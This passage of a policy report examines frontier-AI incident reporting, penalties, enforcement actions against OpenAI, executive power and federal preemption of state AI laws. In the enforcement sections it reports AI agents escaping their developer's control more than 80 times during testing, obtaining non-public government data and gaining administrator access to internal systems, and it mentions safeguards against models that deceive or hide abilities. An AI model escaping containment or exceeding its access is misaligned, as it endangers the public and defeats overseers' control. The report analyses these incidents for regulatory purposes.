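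American cybersecurity law is moving towards the same combination. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. It exempts the reports from records requests and bars their use in court, but plaintiffs can still seek a company's other records. Drafters of an AI statute could copy these clauses almost word for word. However, the reporting duty depends on a detailed federal rule, and the agency responsible missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it. Drafters who want reports soon should put the main definitions and deadlines in the statute itself.

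### Choosing a design

A drafter could sensibly require companies to submit a structured summary of every major evaluation and keep the full results for officials to inspect on request. The fictional company would report its score of 61%, the 50% threshold, the number of questions and attempts, who ran the test and whether the model's refusals were turned off. It would also report that its red team had found nine working methods, without describing them. Officials could then ask for the transcripts of the worst cases and, each year, read the full results of a few evaluations picked at random. This would give them most of the benefit of Chaudhry's raw data with far less to store and protect.

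Secrecy should depend on what a document contains. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards need to stay secret at least until the developer has fixed the flaw, and details that would help someone make a weapon need to stay secret permanently. But the public can safely know how many tests a company ran, how many incidents it reported and how long it took to report them. Publicity can do some good by itself. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) found that American state laws requiring companies to tell people about stolen data reduced identity theft from such breaches by about 6%. However, California's anonymous totals may not stay anonymous, because there are only a handful of large developers. If the state reports a single incident in a year when one company was in the news, people will guess which company it was.

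A security agency has the cleared staff and secure systems that a civil regulator may lack. But it may withhold a warning or want to use the dangerous ability itself, while a civil regulator is more likely to warn other developers. California chose its disaster agency and New York its financial regulator, and neither has much experience with weapons science. These offices can handle most incident reports, but they need a way to pass the few most sensitive ones to federal specialists.

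NASA's experience is a reason to have developers report near misses, at least, to a body that doesn't impose penalties. If a model got out of its test environment and did no damage, its developer could report to a neutral office that removes the company's name and warns other developers. If the model caused harm, the report should go to a regulator that can act on it. Developers would need to know in advance which office to call, because staff won't have time to argue about definitions during an emergency.

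A developer that operates in California, New York and the EU will soon have three reporting deadlines and two definitions for the same incident. If the incident is an attack, the person best able to stop it may spend the first day filling in forms. SIIA asked BIS in 2024 to align its reports with those of other countries. New York has taken a step in that direction by letting its new office approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. No mandatory federal standard for AI incidents exists yet, but the states could agree on a common form without waiting for Congress.

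## Penalties, legal authority and enforcement so far

A developer that files a false report, or none, risks a penalty whose size depends mostly on where it operates. The American states set maximums in dollars, the EU ties its maximum to the company's turnover, and the two main bills in Congress would impose daily penalties.

| Law or bill | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Power over the model |
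|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | – |
| New York RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | State attorney general | Same as New York | – |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
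| FRONTIER Act | US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Emergency suspension or restriction |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | Slowdown or shutdown |

### How each enforcer would act

A state attorney general has to take the developer to court. In Illinois nobody else can sue under the Act, and the size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation was, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The National Law Review lists the breaches that carry a penalty: missing reports, misleading statements about catastrophic risk, skipped audits, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own framework. Reasonable statements made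 in good faith are exempt. Illinois's emergency agency can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement.

These penalties apply only to large frontier developers, as do those in California's penalty clause. A developer below the $500 million revenue threshold must still publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under these clauses if it doesn't.

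Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also encourages them to write vague ones, since a promise to "consider further testing" is hard to break. The best remedy is to set minimum rules for frameworks, as the FRONTIER Act would do.

The European Commission can fine a provider without going to court first, although the provider can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for breaking the rules on general-purpose models, and can fine it just as much for giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a demand to restrict one.

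Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. It could also demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then appeal to a federal court in Washington. Wilful violations would be crimes.

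These safeguards make the power harder to abuse, but the threshold is very high. A model that kept breaking into other companies' systems might not pose enough danger to count as a catastrophic risk.

The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident, once it had consulted the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) identifies a gap in the bill, which covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

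Congress would also have to reconcile the two bills. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through Commerce's emergency orders. That would leave Homeland Security's shutdown power in doubt in the most serious cases.

### What the penalties cost a large developer

The table's example is a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day. The daily penalties are based on one violation that lasts 30 days.

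| Penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First violation in any of the three states | $1 million | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary breach | $30 million | 0.06% | 5 hours |
| Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $60 million | 0.12% | 11 hours |
| FRONTIER Act, breach of an emergency order | $300 million | 0.6% | 2 days |
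| Kill Switch Act, defiance of an emergency order | $600 million | 1.2% | 4 days |
| EU maximum | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The revenue comparison shows whether a company would notice a fine. Whether the fine deters a breach depends on what the company gains by it and how likely it is to get caught. A company that cares only about money will obey if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

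Suppose the developer's framework requires a test that would delay a new model by 30 days. The model will earn $5 billion a year, so the delay postpones about $411 million of revenue. Most customers would wait, but the company expects to lose a quarter of that, about $103 million, to rivals. If it has a 30% chance of getting caught skipping the test, the penalty must exceed about $340 million to make the test financially worthwhile. A $3 million state penalty has an expected cost of $0.9 million. The EU maximum has an expected cost of $450 million, which exceeds the $103 million loss, but a fine of a tenth of the maximum would have an expected cost below that loss.

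Daily penalties have a similar limit. A model that earns $5 billion a year brings in $13.7 million a day, more than the $10 million daily penalty for breaking a FRONTIER Act emergency order. Deterring its developer would therefore also depend on the threat of prosecution.

The calculation leaves out several consequences that can hurt a developer much more than the fine. If a court finds that a developer lied about its tests, customers and investors have reason to doubt its other claims. People harmed by the model can sue under ordinary liability law and use the court's findings to support their case. A judge can also order the company to change how it operates. Like the fine, these consequences follow only if an outsider discovers the breach.

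The total penalty also depends on how violations are counted. If a company released four models without the tests it had promised, a court might count one violation or four. If it counted each day of noncompliance, the total could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Drafters should therefore specify what counts as a single violation.

A fine set as a percentage of turnover grows with the company, but the EU's fixed alternative could be severe for a small one. The hypothetical start-up in the section on coverage averaged about $13 million a year in revenue, less than its maximum EU fine of €15 million. The Commission would be unlikely to impose that much, because it must keep fines proportionate.

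### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a newly released coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

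In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

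The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty is known to have followed.

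OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the dispute exposes a weakness in the law, which let the company write the rule, interpret it and run the tests that decided whether it applied. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they tend to read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. A safety framework is neither a contract nor a criminal law, so it is unclear which approach a judge would take. A legislature could settle this by requiring courts to read an ambiguous safeguard in favour of public safety, and by providing that a clarification applies only to later releases.

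### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest enforcement action so far relies on older law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it threatens a community or a large number of people.

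Neither claim depends on SB 53's definitions of a catastrophe or a critical safety incident, which don't describe the breach well. The "unlawful" part of the competition law also allows claims based on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still be relevant.

Before suing, Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. The inquiry extended to other cybersecurity incidents and risks, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The inquiry produced information that the public didn't have. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint cites more than 80 occasions when, by OpenAI's own account, agents escaped its control during testing. Nobody has confirmed that all of these were cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian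 government websites in June, and that its agents gained administrator access to critical internal systems.

A subpoena has not produced all the information Bonta's office sought. The office said the full scope was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the office, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. He added that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found.

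Bonta wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation. At that rate, 400 violations would add up to SB 53's $1 million, and courts have sometimes counted violations in the hundreds of thousands. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation of this law and a related one.

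No court has ruled on Bonta's claims. If he wins, a judge could in effect write enforceable containment rules for OpenAI's tests, but they would bind only OpenAI and would come after years of litigation. General law fits a case like this better than SB 53 does, but it gives developers little advance notice of what they must do.

California also has leverage over OpenAI through concessions that Attorney General Bonta negotiated when the company restructured in 2025. These included a promise to prioritise safety, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Few other developers need a state's consent to reorganise, so this isn't a model for a general mandate.

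### Other states, the FTC and the Commission

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, a Republican, has also sued OpenAI, relying partly on the state's general consumer-protection law. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, he asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it. If a court granted the injunction, it would impose outside oversight that Florida's legislature never enacted. No ruling has been confirmed. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, a separate issue from testing.

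The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. No charge or settlement is known. The FTC could treat a false claim about safety tests as deception, but it generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of it. Such an order can require testing even if the company never promised any, as the FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid did. The agency had alleged that Rite Aid failed to check the accuracy of its facial recognition system. In a contested case, though, the FTC would have to show that a lack of testing had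 caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.

In Europe, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it doesn't have to publish its requests. No fine under these rules is known, which is unsurprising after four months. The Commission opened its case against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and took two years to impose a €120 million fine. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

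### What a president can do without Congress

An executive order tells federal officials how to use the powers they already have. It can't create a new duty for private companies unless a statute or the Constitution authorizes it. The Supreme Court applied this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

The 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act for its authority. The Act's information clause is a fairly good basis for asking developers questions but a poor one for requiring them to run tests, and it doesn't let officials block a release.

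A bolder president might try the Defense Production Act's other main power, which lets the government require companies to fill defence contracts before other orders and allocate materials and services. Officials could perhaps use it to get priority access to a model for testing. Using it to create a general licensing system would be much riskier. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political significance, and Congress did not have language models in mind when it passed the Act in 1950.

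The penalty for refusing to answer is also out of date. A wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, which the $50 billion developer earns in about six seconds. A refusal can also bring up to a year in prison, which is a more serious threat to an executive.

A new president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with the 2023 order. The voluntary testing arrangement he created in June 2026 is just as easy to cancel. Repealing a final regulation is slower, because the agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that survive in court. The 2023 order never produced a final rule on reporting, so Trump could reverse it without going through that process. A statute lasts longest, though an administration can still decline to enforce it. Letting state attorneys general enforce a federal law, as the FRONTIER Act would, reduces that risk.

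### Compelled speech and trade secrets

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually accept a duty to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, but they are more suspicious of a duty to state an opinion.

Two 2024 rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California are a warning to drafters. In one, the court blocked a requirement for social media companies to report their policies on content such as hate speech and disinformation. In the other, it blocked a duty to assess how online services might harm children. The court treated that duty as compelled speech even though companies would have given the assessments to the state only on request and wouldn't have had to publish them.

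SB 53 also requires companies to describe and assess risks, so a developer could try the same argument. The state would reply that whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is a factual question that tests can answer, whereas people disagree about what counts as hate speech. That reply is good for the biology exam score of 61% but weaker for a statement that the remaining risk is "acceptable", which is a judgment. A careful drafter would ask for facts wherever possible, such as the score, the threshold, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. A duty to run a test is safer still because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

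The most relevant pending case is xAI's challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues both that the law forces it to speak and that the law takes its trade secrets without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires when the government takes private property (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). xAI also filed a constitutional challenge to Colorado's AI Act on 9 April 2026 (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*).

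The California case has reached an appeals court. Supporters of the state had until 22 July to file briefs. CAIDP, which supports the state, wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in the year. No ruling is confirmed. The Open Markets Institute, which also supports the law, thinks the case could shape transparency rules in other states and in Congress.

The property argument is weaker against the frontier laws because they let developers redact trade secrets. A 1984 Supreme Court ruling on pesticide data also favours them. The Court held that a company may be owed compensation if the government promises to keep data secret and then discloses it, but not if the company knew the disclosure rules when it submitted the data. A mandate should therefore state in advance which parts of a report officials may share or publish.

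### Who may override state law

When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails. Congress can also explicitly displace state rules, which is called preemption. A president can't do this alone, although Trump has tried to get a similar result through lawsuits and funding.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The whole programme is worth $42.5 billion. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the administration's effort, which had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's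 *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

The order has a weak legal basis. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and no federal statute on frontier models exists. It could argue that a state law burdens interstate trade, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on pork production that affected farmers across the country. The funding threat raises another legal problem because Congress normally sets the conditions on federal grants.

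In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have blocked for three years state laws on how companies develop AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance and another industry group supported the draft, while Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO criticised its preemption clause.

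The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target, but a state could argue that duties already in force aren't "new". The summary gives no end date, so the bar could last longer than the three years in the draft.

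Under the federal bill, states would keep their laws of general application, and their attorneys general could choose to receive reports and enforce the act. California's suit against OpenAI could probably still have gone ahead, since nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to every business.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the clause into a federal floor, displacing weaker state laws and leaving more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of the month Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released any bill text.

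The text will have to specify whether courts compare whole statutes or individual duties. Suppose a federal law requires annual audits and incident reports within five days, while a state requires reports within 72 hours but no audits. A court comparing whole statutes would have to decide whether the state's faster reporting outweighed its lack of audits. Comparing each duty separately would be simpler, and a developer would follow the stricter rule on each.

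### Uniformity or experiment

One argument for a single national rule is that a model released in California is available in Illinois the same day, and a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state line. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Large states can also set rules for the whole country without the consent of people elsewhere.

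CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and concerns state AI laws in general, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. The frontier laws impose a much smaller burden. They exempt small companies and share most of their definitions. Latham & Watkins expects developers that comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028.

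Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued on the same panel that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. The frontier laws support his argument, since Illinois added an audit that California had left out, and the FRONTIER Act then borrowed much of its wording. Fiefia also criticised the three-year freeze in the June draft, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines, the subject of the FRONTIER Act, to the federal government.

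A federal floor is better while nobody knows which tests and audits work best. It sets a minimum for every state and lets state legislatures respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. But companies will still face some differences between states, and a badly designed state rule could slow releases nationwide.

Illinois already lets its emergency agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements. A developer that complies with the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's. If every state did this, a good federal law could produce much of the uniformity that companies want without preempting state laws, and states could still refuse to recognize a weak one.

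### The companies and their critics

OpenAI similarly asked California, in a 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, to treat companies that meet federal or European standards as complying with state safety rules, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch. OpenAI later backed the Illinois law, and in September 2026 Reuters reported that it was calling for mandatory national rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigns for a single national standard and against some supporters of state laws. These positions are compatible if OpenAI accepts regulation but wants one regulator.

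Anthropic has been more supportive of state action. It endorsed SB 53 before it passed, though it said it would prefer a federal law, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban in 2025. In early 2026 the company gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Anthropic already did much of what these laws require, so complying costs it less than it would a company starting from nothing.

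Civil-society groups fear that companies will accept a modest federal law mainly to get rid of stronger state ones. Trump objects to regulation that might slow the industry and prefers self-policing. Representative Ted Lieu falls between the two. He told Bloomberg Government that industry should ask itself whether it wants one federal regulator or 50 state ones, but he would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

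### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January 2027 and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, a delaying tactic. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

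Some Republicans might agree. In a survey that Hendrix cites, 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and several Republicans have sponsored bills. But changing the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor makes a deal harder, because the White House and much of the industry want preemption in exchange for new duties. A compromise could set a firm federal standard for a few years and then let states exceed it, but it would have to give states enough authority in the meantime to satisfy members like Lieu.

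Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before this Congress ends on 3 January. He is also drafting a bill that would set a federal floor for testing, auditing and disclosure. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. That timetable now looks unrealistic because the bill is still being revised.

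Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the December panel, didn't expect a federal law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident there would be one. Nat Purser, whose institute favours compulsory audits, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Butler and Fiefia are probably right to doubt that a law will pass in the next 12 months, because the parties haven't agreed on preemption and the president can veto a bill he dislikes.

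States will probably act first. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Those attorneys general can already investigate developers under consumer-protection laws. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would require safety protocols and incident reports.
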